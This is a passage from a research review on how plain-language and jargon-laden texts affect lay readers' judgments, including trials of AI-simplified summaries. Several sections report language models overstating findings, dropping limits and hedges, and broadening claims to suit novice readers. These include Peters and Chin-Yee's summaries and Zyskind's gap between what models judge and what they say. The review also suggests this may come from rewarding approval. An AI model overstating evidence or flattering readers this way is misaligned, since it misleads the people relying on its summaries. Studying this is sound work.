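Bennett and McLaughlin, whose meta-analysis Väth and colleagues cite as confirming the general effect, pooled 60 experiments on lay people from 28 publications. On average, neuroscience text or images raised judgments by a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.31). The results varied widely, and the range they would expect for the effect in a new setting runs from −0.22 to 0.72. There were also signs that small studies with null results had gone unpublished. When Bennett and McLaughlin removed eight outliers, the average fell to 0.20, and they found these differences among the remaining studies:

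| Type of study | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People saw material both with and without neuroscience | 0.28 |
| People saw only one kind | 0.18 |
| One kind only: satisfaction, quality or felt understanding | 0.28 |
| One kind only: convincingness or agreement | 0.09 |

Bennett and McLaughlin's comparison suggests that irrelevant neuroscience changes how people feel about a text but does little to change whether they accept its claims. This is good news for novice evaluators, because acceptance is what matters in the end, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Bennett and McLaughlin thought of it only after seeing the data, and 11 of the 18 studies of convincingness were McCabe and Castel's image experiment and its ten replications. But the other seven also found little or no effect (between −0.08 and 0.12).

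Mock trials gave mixed results. Evidence of a brain abnormality can make a defendant seem less to blame but also more dangerous, so it may push jurors toward both leniency and severity, and the average verdict hardly changes.

The effect is probably larger when people see both versions, because the version without neuroscience then seems to lack something. In one experiment, a brain image raised ratings by half a standard deviation if people had already seen the material without it, and not at all if they saw the image first. A novice evaluator usually gets only one explanation of an answer, so the smaller effect is more relevant. The larger effect may apply when two experts disagree and only one talks about the brain.

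The experiment by Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah (2014), which the meta-analysis also covers, is perhaps the most relevant to novice evaluators. Participants read about a flawed psychological study, with or without irrelevant neuroscience. The neuroscience raised their sense of understanding by almost one standard deviation, but it did not make the study more convincing or affect their ability to detect the flaw. Deleting it would have corrected their inflated sense of understanding without making them more likely to find the flaw.

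### A meaningless equation and invented words

Irrelevant mathematics can also impress people who can't assess it. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research from two abstracts. One abstract had an extra sentence with an equation taken from an unrelated paper, which made no sense there. Participants tended to rate that abstract higher, except those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. The neuroscientists in the 2008 study had similarly resisted irrelevant neuroscience.

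The strongest support for deleting jargon comes from *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025), which reports nine experiments with 6,698 people. One of the circular explanations tested was that food waste in landfills increases greenhouse gas emissions because it undergoes chemical transformations that produce greenhouse gases. The version with jargon specified the transformations as "hydrolysis and acidogenesis". In an experiment with 1,014 people, adding such terms raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale. It did not raise satisfaction with complete explanations, which set out each step between cause and effect. These results match the pattern in the 2008 study, on different topics and with a much larger sample.

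Cruz and Lombrozo also tested why this happens. Lay readers noticed gaps in circular explanations, but when there was jargon they assumed that it filled the gaps. Jargon had this effect even when the words were invented, such as "dryholysis", so people cannot have been learning anything from the terms. The advantage of jargon shrank by about half, from roughly 1.1 points to 0.5, after people tried to write their own explanation. A follow-up question that only the complete explanation could answer had a similar, slightly weaker effect.

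When jargon replaced ordinary words in a complete explanation, satisfaction fell by 0.39 points. Technical terms may hide gaps in content but get in the way of content that is there, which would reconcile these results with the opposite finding that easy texts persuade more. In *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025) ask whether avoiding jargon also has both benefits and drawbacks.

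### What deleting jargon can do

Deleting irrelevant technical material removes a false cue of quality, and in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments lay readers were then more likely to recognize an empty explanation as empty. But a plain-language explanation can easily contain other false cues. The 2015 experiments showed that readers prefer longer explanations, and *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports that they also prefer explanations that give the phenomenon a vacuous label.

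A more serious limit is that the bad explanations in most of these studies were circular, and a reader can detect circularity without knowing the subject, by comparing the explanation with what it is supposed to explain. The findings being explained were also true, and Fernandez-Duque and colleagues told participants that all of them came from solid research. People who rated a circular explanation highly were too easily satisfied, but they were not accepting a wrong answer.

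The wrong answer to the screening question gives a reason, so it is not circular, and it looks complete. Suppose an expert adds technical language to it: "This validated immunoassay has a sensitivity of 90%, so a positive result implies a 90% probability of disease." Taking out "validated immunoassay" might make the answer less impressive, and some readers would then reject it. But they would reject the right answer just as readily if it lost the same phrase. Removing the phrase does not make the mistake easier to see, because the mistake was already stated in plain words.

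Someone also has to decide which technical details are irrelevant, and a novice can't. A lay editor would see "a specificity of 95%" in the right answer as no more necessary than "validated immunoassay" in the wrong one, but nobody can work out that the answer is 15% without the specificity.

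## Plain texts, belief and confidence

Removing decorative jargon makes lay readers less easily impressed, at least by empty explanations, but rewriting a whole text in easy language seems to have the opposite effect. Lay readers tend to believe a claim more when the supporting text is easy to understand, and they become more confident that they can judge the claim themselves. Psychologists call this the easiness effect, and it is the main evidence against requiring plain language.

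### One claim, an easy text or a hard one

Much of the evidence comes from the German psychologist Lisa Scharrer and her colleagues. In their usual experiment, an imaginary friend wants to know whether a scientific claim is true, for example that eating chillies lowers blood pressure. The participant reads a text that supports the claim, in an easy or a difficult version, and rates how far they agree with it. They also rate how much they would like to settle the question in each of these ways:

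- decide now, from what they already know
- look for more information and then decide for themselves
- find a competent expert and accept that expert's judgment.

Translating the technical terms doesn't give readers the background they need to judge the claim, so they should want an expert's help about as much after reading either version.

In two experiments reported in *The seduction of easiness* (Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues, 2012), easy arguments persuaded readers more than difficult ones, made them more confident in their own evaluation and left them less inclined to turn to an expert. In *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021) describe the effects in this line of work as medium to large.

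The researchers had written those texts themselves, so real articles might not have the same effect. Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues (2017) therefore used published articles in *When science becomes too easy*. As Fradera (2017) describes in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*, 73 Germans with an average age of 34 and varied levels of education each read four health articles without knowing where they had appeared. Two came from outlets for specialists, such as Springer Medizin, and two from the popular press, such as the tabloid *Bild*. Both kinds increased agreement with the claim, but the popular articles did so more. After reading the popular articles, participants were also more confident in their own judgment and less likely to say they needed an expert.

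The readers did not rate the popular articles as more credible, though. *The Easiness Effect* (2017), a science educator's blog post, quotes the researchers' suggestion that lay people separate what official science would call credible from "what they personally accept as true". If so, a trial that measured only credibility would have missed the change in acceptance.

Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* questions the finding, citing the small sample, the moderate effect and psychology's poor replication record. It also doubts that people would be as confident about tectonic uplift as about coffee and strokes. Another drawback of using real articles is that they differ in more than difficulty. A tabloid may leave out doubts that a digest for doctors keeps, so readers may have agreed more with its claims because they were firmer,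 not because they were easier to read.

### Plain summaries of research

Later experiments address some of this criticism. In a preregistered study reported in *Straight From the Scientist's Mouth* (Kerwer et al., 2021), 166 students read both plain summaries and ordinary abstracts of published psychology papers. They understood the plain summaries better, found them more credible and felt more able to make a decision based on them.

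Salzmann and colleagues (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, turned four of the same pairs into animated videos of about two minutes. They showed 179 students from subjects other than psychology either the four plain videos or the four scientific ones. The students then rated several statements from 1 to 7, with these average results:

| Statement | Plain | Scientific | Difference in standard deviations |
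|---|---|---|---|
| The summary is comprehensible | 5.68 | 5.13 | 0.67 |
| The summary is trustworthy | 5.16 | 4.56 | 0.57 |
| I can evaluate whether the study is correct | 3.52 | 3.11 | 0.31 |
| I can decide without further information | 3.14 | 2.92 | 0.16 (not significant) |

The plain videos clearly raised trust. They had less effect on students' confidence in their own judgment, which stayed below the middle of the scale even for the plain videos. These studies also show little sign that easy texts stop people from looking further. Students who saw plain videos were about as interested in following up the research as the others, and Kerwer's readers were more interested in the full paper after a plain summary.

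Plain summaries are usually longer than abstracts, and the plain videos were also slightly longer. In the experiments by Weisberg and colleagues, padding alone made explanations more satisfying, so length may explain some of the difference in trust.

The largest experiment on the question, which Salzmann and colleagues discuss, found no easiness effect. Jonas and colleagues (2023) varied how easy research summaries were to read and how scientific they looked. Summaries that looked scientific were more credible to readers, but easy wording made no significant difference. With 1,467 readers, this is strong evidence against a large and general effect on credibility. It is consistent with the 2017 result, in which agreement changed but credibility ratings did not differ. Kerwer and Salzmann did not ask people whether they agreed with a claim, so the evidence on acceptance still comes mostly from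 Scharrer's group and its small samples. The most consistent finding is that people feel more able to judge after reading plain texts.

Kerwer's readers had understood more, so part of their extra confidence may have been justified. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler reply, much as Goldman would, that understanding a snippet about a topic does not equip anyone to evaluate whether it is valid. Neither study of summaries tested how accurately people judge after each kind of text, which would be needed to settle how much of the confidence is excessive.

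### When the claim is wrong

Most of these experiments didn't use claims chosen for being false, so they can't show whether readers accept false claims. The 2017 study used real articles, and the studies by Kerwer and Salzmann used summaries of published research. Many of Scharrer's other experiments used invented claims so that no participant would have heard them before. Accepting an invented claim is a mistake in that no research supports it, but those experiments had no true claims for comparison.

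In the clearest case, Scharrer, Pape and Stadtler (2022, *Watch Out*) gave 41 people without medical training short online texts that argued for fictitious health claims, which Salzmann and colleagues class as false but plausible. The easy texts were more persuasive than the difficult ones. Easy wording can therefore increase the share of wrong answers that people accept (F in the earlier notation). Because every claim was false, the experiment can't show whether easy wording would have increased acceptance of right answers (H) by more. If it raised both by the same amount, novices would accept more wrong answers without becoming more accurate, like the readers of plain version A in the hypothetical trial.

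The 2021 experiment by Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler included both right and wrong claims. In it, 43 students who strongly believed that humans are causing climate change each read four texts about its causes. Two texts attributed it to human activities (methane emissions and deforestation), and two to natural cycles in the sun's activity or the earth's orbit, claims the researchers call scientifically untenable. Every text stated its claim in simple words, and only the difficulty of the explanation that followed varied.

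For the human causes, easy texts raised agreement by about 0.5, relative to how much the difference between the two versions varied from person to person. On the same scale, they raised the author's credibility by 0.8 and students' trust in their own judgment by 0.5, and lowered their wish for an expert by 0.7. For the natural causes, all these effects were about 0.2 or smaller, and none was significant.

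Plain language appeared to improve discrimination, because students accepted the right claims more readily but not the wrong ones. But the researchers had selected students who already held the right belief, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a claim being true from the effect of it matching what the reader thinks. People with a mistaken belief might also accept the claims that match it more readily, and so become worse at telling right claims from wrong ones. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest effect on the wrong claims, and for agreement the difference between the two kinds of claim was not quite significant (p = 0.066).

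In the screening question from earlier, for example, many people already assume that a positive result from a test that catches 90% of cases means a 90% chance of disease. For them, the wrong answer fits what they already believe, so it may gain more from plain wording than the right one does.

### Why easy texts persuade

Researchers have proposed two mechanisms. One is that people take ease of reading as a sign of truth. An easy text feels familiar and pleasant. Earlier experiments on other kinds of statements found that people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easy to process.

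People also take an easy text as a sign of an easy subject. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* quotes the 2017 paper's suggestion that simplified accounts "may induce the impression of having already obtained a fairly complete picture". Someone who reads that most positive screening results are false alarms may conclude there is little more to know, and never ask whether this also holds for patients with symptoms.

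These mechanisms lead to different predictions. If people only think the subject is easy enough for them to judge, telling them it is complex should remove the effect. Scharrer's group tried this in 2014, and the effect shrank but did not disappear, which suggests that both mechanisms may contribute. The Psychologist notes that Kerwer's team attributed their results to feelings of familiarity and positive emotion but did not test that explanation.

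People who are more confident in their own judgment should also find it easier to reject a claim. Goldberg and Carmichael (2017), whose experiment Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler discuss, found something like this for political policies. When the language was simple, people gave higher ratings to policies they agreed with and lower ratings to policies they opposed. However, simple language may just have helped them see which policies they opposed. The climate experiment avoided this problem by stating every claim plainly, and its easy texts did not make students reject the natural causes more firmly.

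Part of the effect may come from difficult texts putting readers off. When the climate students justified their judgments of difficult texts, about a third mentioned how hard the text was to understand, but few mentioned ease when the text was easy. Average agreement with the claims also fell after difficult texts, from about 4.1 out of 7 before reading to 3.87. It rose to 4.40 after easy texts, so roughly two-fifths of the gap between the versions came from readers becoming more doubtful.

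This complicates the case against plain language, because the expert version can also mislead novices, who may reject a right answer because it is full of jargon. Making every answer hard to read protects them from wrong answers only by making them stricter, so they reject more right answers too.

### Attempts to reduce the effect

Several experiments have tested whether researchers can remove the bias without making the text harder to read. Salzmann and colleagues review the earlier attempts and report a new one.

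| Remedy | What it changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting the claim as controversial (2013) | Easy wording had less effect on agreement and on trust in one's own decision | Easy texts still seemed more credible and still reduced the wish for an expert |
| Telling readers that the topic is complex (2014) | The easiness effect became weaker | Some of the effect |
| Attributing the text to a source of low credibility (2019) | It did not remove the advantage of easy texts | Easy texts still persuaded more |
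| Warning that fact-checkers dispute the text (2022) | Readers agreed less, trusted the text less and wanted an expert more | Easy texts were still more persuasive than difficult ones |
| Showing a video about the bias (2025) | Nothing significant | The whole effect |

The warnings made people more skeptical of easy and difficult texts alike. This was useful when all the claims were false, but an evaluator who reacted the same way to right answers would have become stricter without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Warnings attached mainly to wrong answers can improve that ability, but someone must already know which answers are wrong, and novice evaluators are often used because nobody does.

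The result for untrustworthy sources is more worrying. Goldman suggested that novices look beyond the arguments to the expert's credentials and interests. If a source can partly make up for poor credentials by writing clearly, a plain-language requirement could weaken that check too.

Salzmann's four-and-a-half-minute video explained the easiness effect, its causes and how to counteract it. Average trust in the summaries was 4.75 among students who had seen the video and 4.90 among those who had not, but the difference was not significant. The videos that had reduced other biases were often much longer, about half an hour in several studies, and used everyday examples or exercises. The students also watched at home, where they may not have paid attention. A better video might do more, but knowing about the bias does not seem to be enough to counteract it.

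Telling readers that a claim is controversial looks like the most promising of these remedies, because it reduced the effect on their trust in their own decision. This result also fits the climate experiment, where easy wording had no detectable effect when a text contradicted what students believed. In both cases, seeing a disagreement may have reminded readers that they could not settle the question by themselves.

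### Why jargon can persuade too

Thomm and Bromme (2011) found that lay readers rated texts as more credible when they had features that made them look scientific, such as references and details of method. Along with the studies of irrelevant neuroscience, this seems to contradict the easiness effect. A plain-language requirement would then remove one source of unearned trust and add another, and its net effect would depend on which is larger.

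The studies' results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. Irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more satisfying but had little effect on whether people agreed with them, whereas Scharrer's easy texts increased agreement. If so, easy wording would be the greater danger for an evaluator. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Thomm and Bromme's scientific features raised credibility, which is closer to agreement than satisfaction is. Cruz and Lombrozo also found that jargon could raise or lower ratings on the same satisfaction scale, depending on where they put it.

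People may also react to contrast. Neuroscience had a larger effect on people who saw material both with and without it, and in several of the easiness experiments each person read both easy and difficult texts. However, each of Salzmann's students saw only one kind of video, and those who saw the plain ones still trusted them more. Contrast might explain why Kerwer's readers felt more able to decide from plain summaries while Salzmann's viewers showed no significant difference on a similar question. It does not explain why ease and jargon both persuade people.

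The effect of jargon seems to depend mostly on how much of the text it makes hard to follow. A technical phrase in an otherwise readable explanation can suggest expertise without making the explanation harder to understand, as "validated immunoassay" does in the wrong answer to the screening question. If most of the sentences are technical, the reader can't follow the argument and starts to doubt it. This would explain why jargon helped empty explanations and hurt complete ones in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments.

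In their experiment, Jonas and colleagues varied scientific appearance and easy wording independently. The benefit of looking scientific did not depend on how easy the text was, which supports treating the two as separate features. Jonas and Rosman (2024) later found that easy wording can sometimes offset the influence of a scientific style, particularly when the science is not very complex. Which feature persuades more therefore seems to depend on the material.

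None of these studies increased jargon step by step to find where it stops impressing people and starts to put them off, so the account remains a plausible guess. *Communicating Psychological Research Findings to the Public* (2025), a plan for an experiment, comes close. It proposes to compare plain summaries that keep technical terms with ones that replace them, but it focuses on how trustworthy, warm and competent the authors seem, not on whether readers catch errors.

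If the account is right, even the defender of a wrong answer could gain both advantages by writing short, clear sentences and adding two references and a percentage, while complying with most plain-language rules. Banning references would not be a good solution, because an evaluator with time to check them would need them.

### When more belief is a benefit

Defenders of plain language can reply that people often trust good science too little. If a summary is true and accurately simplified, readers benefit from believing it and from feeling confident enough to act on it. Salzmann and colleagues accept this, provided the science is valid. They also cite Markowitz (2024), who found that AI-written texts made scientific ideas more readable and improved comprehension, but also contributed to the easiness effect. The writer in Chemistry World suggests that a little overconfidence might not matter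 as long as readers reach the same verdict as experts.

This reply is convincing for a health agency that publishes summaries its specialists have already checked, because nearly all of those summaries are right. It is much less convincing for a novice evaluator, who has to catch wrong answers.

A better argument for giving evaluators plain texts is that wrong answers may already be easy to read. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler note that pseudoscience and conspiracy theories often rely on simple explanations. A novice who has to choose between a simple wrong answer and a technical right one is likely to lean toward the wrong one, just as people chose worse when only the bad explanation contained neuroscience. Requiring both sides to write plainly would remove that advantage, and could help novices tell right answers from wrong ones even if it also made them readier to believe each side. The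 easiness experiments gave readers one text for each claim, so they did not test this. The rule would work only where someone can impose it on everyone, as a court could with two expert witnesses but nobody could on the internet.

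## What plain versions teach and what they leave out

Plain texts make readers feel more able to judge a claim, and some of that confidence is justified if they have also learned more. Several research groups have tested whether readers learn more, using questions with right and wrong answers. Others have compared summaries with their sources to see what was left out. Both kinds of evidence matter for novice evaluators, because a text can be easy to understand and still omit information they need to judge the claim.

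### What readers learn

The largest trial is Google's *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), which tested 4,563 people on 31 short texts and versions of them simplified by the company's Gemini model. Nobody read about a subject they had a background in. Participants saw the original text, the simplified one or both, and only some in each group could look back at the text while answering. Each text had two multiple-choice questions with five options each.

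Among people who could look back, accuracy was 44.3% with the original texts and 48.2% with the simplified ones (guessing would give 20%). Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from −2 to 2, and simplification raised it by 0.24 on average. The results varied by subject:

| Subject | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Did confidence rise significantly? |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | +14.6 | Yes |
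| Finance | +5.5 | Yes |
| Aerospace and computer science | +3.8 | No |
| Law | +3.5 | Yes |
| Biology | No gain reported | Yes |
| Literature and philosophy | No gain reported | Yes |

In biology and literature, readers became more confident with no reported gain in accuracy, and they probably became slightly less accurate. If accuracy in those two subjects had not changed, the gains in the other four would average about 4.6 points across all six, but the overall gain was only 3.9. That implies an average drop of roughly two points in biology and literature, which could be due to chance.

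The smaller gains could be chance too. The 95% confidence interval for the gain on biomedical papers runs from 8.7 to 20.6, about six points either way, and the other subjects had about as many participants. Guidroz and colleagues call the gains in finance, law and aerospace significant, but a gain of 3.5 points probably isn't if its interval is nearly that wide. The gain on biomedical papers is large and convincing, and some of the hardest questions were about those papers.

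People who could not look back at the text scored up to about nine points lower with both versions, but simplification still helped by about four points, so it did more than help people find the answer on the page. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that greater confidence is not a good proxy for greater comprehension and recommend measuring both.

The trial tested whether readers understood what genuine passages said. It therefore can't show whether simplification would help anyone notice a false passage, and neither can the other comprehension trials.

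A plain version can also seem as good as another but teach less. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) took 50 biomedical abstracts that already had human-written plain summaries. They had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, write six more summaries of each, with different instructions about what to prioritize. Then 150 crowd workers without medical training rated the summaries and answered three multiple-choice questions on each study's motivation, methods and results.

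The workers rated the AI summaries about as highly as the human ones for simplicity, coherence and faithfulness to the source, although the summaries GPT-4 wrote when told to write simply got the lowest ratings for simplicity. Readability formulas, which measure things like syllables and sentence length, scored the AI summaries as easier. But people who read the human summaries answered significantly more questions correctly.

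All seven summaries of an abstract came with the same questions, so a summary that left out information needed for an answer would score badly however clear it was. The experiment therefore can't show whether low scores came from confusing writing or missing content. Either way, readers' ratings did not reflect the difference in scores.

### Summaries fitted to the reader

Plain versions might teach more if readers could influence what goes into them. In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) had 50 lay people read three expert-written plain summaries of Cochrane reviews. For three other reviews, participants first asked a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at least three questions about the abstract. The model then wrote each participant a summary based on the abstract and the conversation.

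Participants' comprehension scores averaged 9.03 with the expert summaries and 9.83 with the personalized ones, a difference of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). Twenty-seven people scored higher with the personalized summaries and 13 scored lower. Participants also rated the personalized summaries higher on all nine qualities, but their ratings had almost no correlation with how much they understood.

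The study's main weakness is that everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice could explain part of the gain. Chan and colleagues chose this order because they worried that skills learned from the chatbot would carry over to the expert summaries. They found no steady improvement from one text to the next within either half of the study, which is some evidence against a practice effect but doesn't rule it out. Only 50 of the 83 people who completed the first stage finished the study. Participants also asked questions about the abstract before they read the personalized summary, so they may have learned more from asking questions than from reading the summary.

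Personalizing summaries also made them less reliable. In a separate test, Chan and colleagues had five models write summaries with and without information about the reader, and used GPT-5.2 to check the results. When GPT-5.2 wrote the summaries without this information, the source abstract supported 97.6% of the simplified claims. This fell to 92.3% when the prompt included a first-person account of the reader's background. Models also add background information, and the share of these additions that medical literature supported fell from 64% to 49%. GPT-5.2 checked each claim against only five excerpts, so many of the unsupported additions may have been true.

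In the same test, neither of the two OpenAI models produced summaries that introduced or amplified biased framing of protected groups. The highest rate was 6.5%, from the small open model Qwen3-4B when it had the reader's background story. None of these rates apply directly to the summaries that the 50 participants read, which Chan and colleagues did not check in this way. But among the participants whose comprehension fell most, they found that some conversations had led to summaries that included speculation or strayed from the main findings.

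A summary built around a novice evaluator's questions can easily leave out what the novice doesn't know to ask about. Someone who doesn't know that symptoms change the meaning of a screening result won't ask about them, so the summary may answer all their questions well and still omit information they need.

### How much simplicity costs

*Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) measured how much content plain versions lose. The researchers ran three experiments with about 200 people each, using ten research papers that had been popular on Reddit. Participants read summaries at three levels of difficulty. The hardest summaries were made up of sentences from the paper and averaged 483 words. The researchers counted how many pieces of information from the hardest version remained in the simplest. People who had never heard of the topic rated how easy each version was to read,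 from 1 to 5.

| Who wrote the simplest version | Information kept | Average length (words) | Gain in reading ease for people new to the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A science writer | 48% | 359 | 1.49 |
| GPT-3, free to cut | 42% | 259 | 1.64 |
| GPT-3.5, told to explain and not cut | 98% | 1,005 | 0.36 |

A plain version that kept nearly everything was twice as long as the original and lost about three-quarters of the gain in ease. The experiments used different participants and models, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that plain versions feel easy in large part because they leave things out. A plain-language requirement that doesn't specify what content to keep will probably produce short versions that omit some of it.

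People who already knew something about a topic found the simplest versions no easier than the hardest, but they skipped more sections of the simplest ones. Each summary had five sections that readers had to click to open, and in the first experiment the most knowledgeable readers skipped about 0.7 more sections of the simplest version than of the hardest. Readers most often skipped the section on the study's limitations, which an evaluator needs to read. It made up 25% of all skipped sections, when 20% would be expected by chance, so the preference was not strong.

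August and colleagues measured only felt understanding, so they can't show whether people new to a topic learned more from the simplest versions.

### Features and limits

Readers seem to learn what a thing does more easily than what it doesn't do. *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (McCall, Carreira and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of "trusted execution environments", protected areas of a computer that isolate a program and its data from the rest of the machine. In the first of two surveys, 469 people each read one of 12 short explanations and answered ten true-or-false questions. They got 86.5% right on what the technology can do but only 71.5% on its limits. Guessing would give 50%.

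People who read a non-technical explanation were more likely to know who could access the protected data, though the difference was significant in only one of four scenarios. Naming a specific threat that the technology prevents, malicious software elsewhere on the computer, helped people recognize that protection in three of the four scenarios. Neither the plainer wording nor the named threat significantly improved answers about the technology's limits.

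For the second survey, with 497 other people, McCall and colleagues added a list of frequently asked questions. The list greatly improved answers to the questions it covered. But on two questions about the technology's limits, in one scenario each, the odds of a correct answer fell by 64% and 74%. Extra detail about how a technology works may have led people to overestimate what it does.

McCall and colleagues point out that the explanations stated most of the features directly, whereas readers had to infer the limits. This difference may fully explain the gap. Even so, if lay readers seldom infer limits, whoever writes the plain version has to state them. Cochrane's template already requires this, and a plain-language requirement for AI systems could do the same.

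### Claims that grow in the summary

AI models often do the opposite and drop limits that the source states clearly. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarized. They classed a text as "generalized" if its conclusions did any of the following:

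- described a whole category without saying how many ("parental warmth is protective")
- reported a result in the present tense, as if it held beyond the people studied
- recommended an action.

If the source did none of these and the summary did, they counted an overgeneralization.

One of the abstracts, on the diabetes drug dulaglutide, concluded that in young people with type 2 diabetes, either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 said the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in youths with the disease. It left out the doses, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index, and it added a claim about safety that was not in the original conclusion.

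Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% already had a generalized conclusion. The table shows the share of summaries that had one, first when Peters and Chin-Yee asked only for a summary, and then when they also said not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
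| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Subtracting the 20% gives the study's headline result, that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized in 26–73% of cases. Asking for accuracy increased overgeneralization in every model in the table except Claude, and over the whole study it nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. They also suggest that people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones, which would make overgeneralization another result of rewarding models for human approval.

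They also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the human ones, which did not differ significantly from the articles. But the digest's writers are experts addressing other experts, so journalists and university press offices might well have done as badly as the models.

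These results are less alarming than they look, for two reasons. The coding depends on grammar, so changing "lowered" to "lowers" counts as an overgeneralization even when the broader claim is true and well supported. The models were also summarizing rather than writing for lay readers. Asking for plain language could make the problem worse, since sentences without doses and durations are easier to read, but the study doesn't test this.

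The models are also out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the coding on current ones. The closest study, *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026), tested whether models correctly report that a research question is still open. It used 40 questions from newly accepted papers and found that models overstated what related papers had established. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied when asked for a judgment, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. All six frontier systems had gaps of at least 30 points between these two rates. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged better but had larger gaps. So better models have not solved the problem, at least for this type of overstatement.

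Expert versions may also be expressing less uncertainty. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging language in abstracts on machine learning and language processing fell by 22.8% after researchers began writing with AI, while assertive language stayed about the same. Other changes in the field could have contributed, but if AI assistance is responsible, it removes some of the stated uncertainty before anyone starts on a plain version.

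### How readers take an unqualified claim

Dropping a "was" or a "may" matters only if readers notice the difference. *Generics in science communication* asked lay people, scientists and AI models to rate conclusions worded in different ways, and found that people took unquantified claims in the present tense ("the treatment is effective") to apply more widely than the same claims in the past tense or with a hedge. Psychologists and biomedical researchers interpreted the unquantified claims more narrowly than lay people did, and found them less credible. They were also more sensitive to the change in tense, lowering their estimates of how widely a claim applied further than lay people did when it was in the past tense.

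A lay reader can take a broader meaning from a sentence than the specialist who wrote or approved it intended. Most of the lay people had university degrees, so the gap may be wider for the general public.

The models erred in the opposite direction from the specialists. ChatGPT-5 rated the claims as more widely applicable than lay people did, and much more credible. When asked how to report a typical finding, 64% of the human participants chose "the study suggests" and 6% chose the unquantified claim. ChatGPT-5 chose the unquantified claim 52% of the time, often because it would be "easiest for non-expert audiences to interpret and use". A model that chooses wording for this reason will broaden claims because its reader is a novice.

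Writers can word claims carefully without losing credibility. People found past-tense claims slightly more credible than unquantified ones. They found hedged claims less credible, and many disliked "might" because a writer could say it without doing a study. Reporting what happened in a study is therefore better than adding "might" throughout the text, and it is no harder to read.

### Which losses would hide an error

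Simplification loss takes four main forms. Each could happen to the right answer to the screening question:

| Loss | Example | What the evaluator would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted limit | The warning about patients with symptoms disappears | The 15% is far too low for someone who is already ill |
| Widened claim | "If 1% of the people tested have the condition" disappears, and the 15% seems to apply to every positive test | The answer depends on who takes the test |
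| Lost uncertainty | "One small study found that the test clears about 95% of healthy people" becomes "the test clears 95 in 100" | Which number to check first |
| Changed meaning | "The test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people" becomes "5% of positive results are wrong" | The expert never claimed this, and the right answer now looks wrong |

Omitting limits and widening claims are the changes most likely to hide an expert's mistake. Experts often conclude more than their evidence supports, and Peters and Chin-Yee cite earlier research that found this to be common in scientific articles. A novice can sometimes catch such a mistake without knowing the subject, for example when an expert describes a 26-week trial and concludes that a drug is safe to take for life. A novice who reads only that researchers tested the drug and that it is safe can't catch the mistake.

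If experts hedge more when they are wrong, their hedges help novices tell right answers from wrong ones, and a plain version that removes the hedges will lower d′. If experts hedge all their answers equally, removing the hedges will only make novices more inclined to accept every answer.

A plain version that changes the expert's meaning can introduce an error that the expert did not make, and the evaluator may then reject a right answer. If the writer instead silently corrects a bad step, the evaluator could approve reasoning that the expert never gave.

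In Google's trial, one simplified text changed the original's meaning in a way that comprehension scores could not measure. The question with the largest improvement, 38 points, was about how a combination of fibrosis and emphysema affects the lungs. The original text calls this condition "increasingly recognized", while the simplified version says it is "becoming more common". Doctors can recognize a disease more often without more people having it, so a reader could answer the question correctly and still wrongly believe that the disease is becoming more common.

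Outright errors of this kind have become rarer in some tests. August and colleagues found incorrect information in 14 of the 120 passages they first generated with GPT-3, and in none of those from GPT-3.5. But one of the researchers did the checking, and a change from "recognized" to "common" is easy to miss.

### Showing both versions

One simple safeguard is to give evaluators both the plain and expert versions. They could benefit without fully understanding the expert version. In the screening example, a reader could see that the expert's last sentence has no counterpart in the plain version and ask why. Numbers are also easy to compare, so a missing dose or duration should stand out, though a change from "was" to "is" probably would not.

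Google's trial included groups who saw both versions, but Guidroz and colleagues report those groups' results only in supplementary charts and draw no conclusions from them. They do suggest letting readers highlight a difficult passage and see a simplified version while keeping the original in view. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, people rated how faithful each summary was with the abstract beside it, and their ratings did not distinguish human summaries from AI ones. This doesn't show that the raters missed anything, because nobody established which summaries were less faithful.

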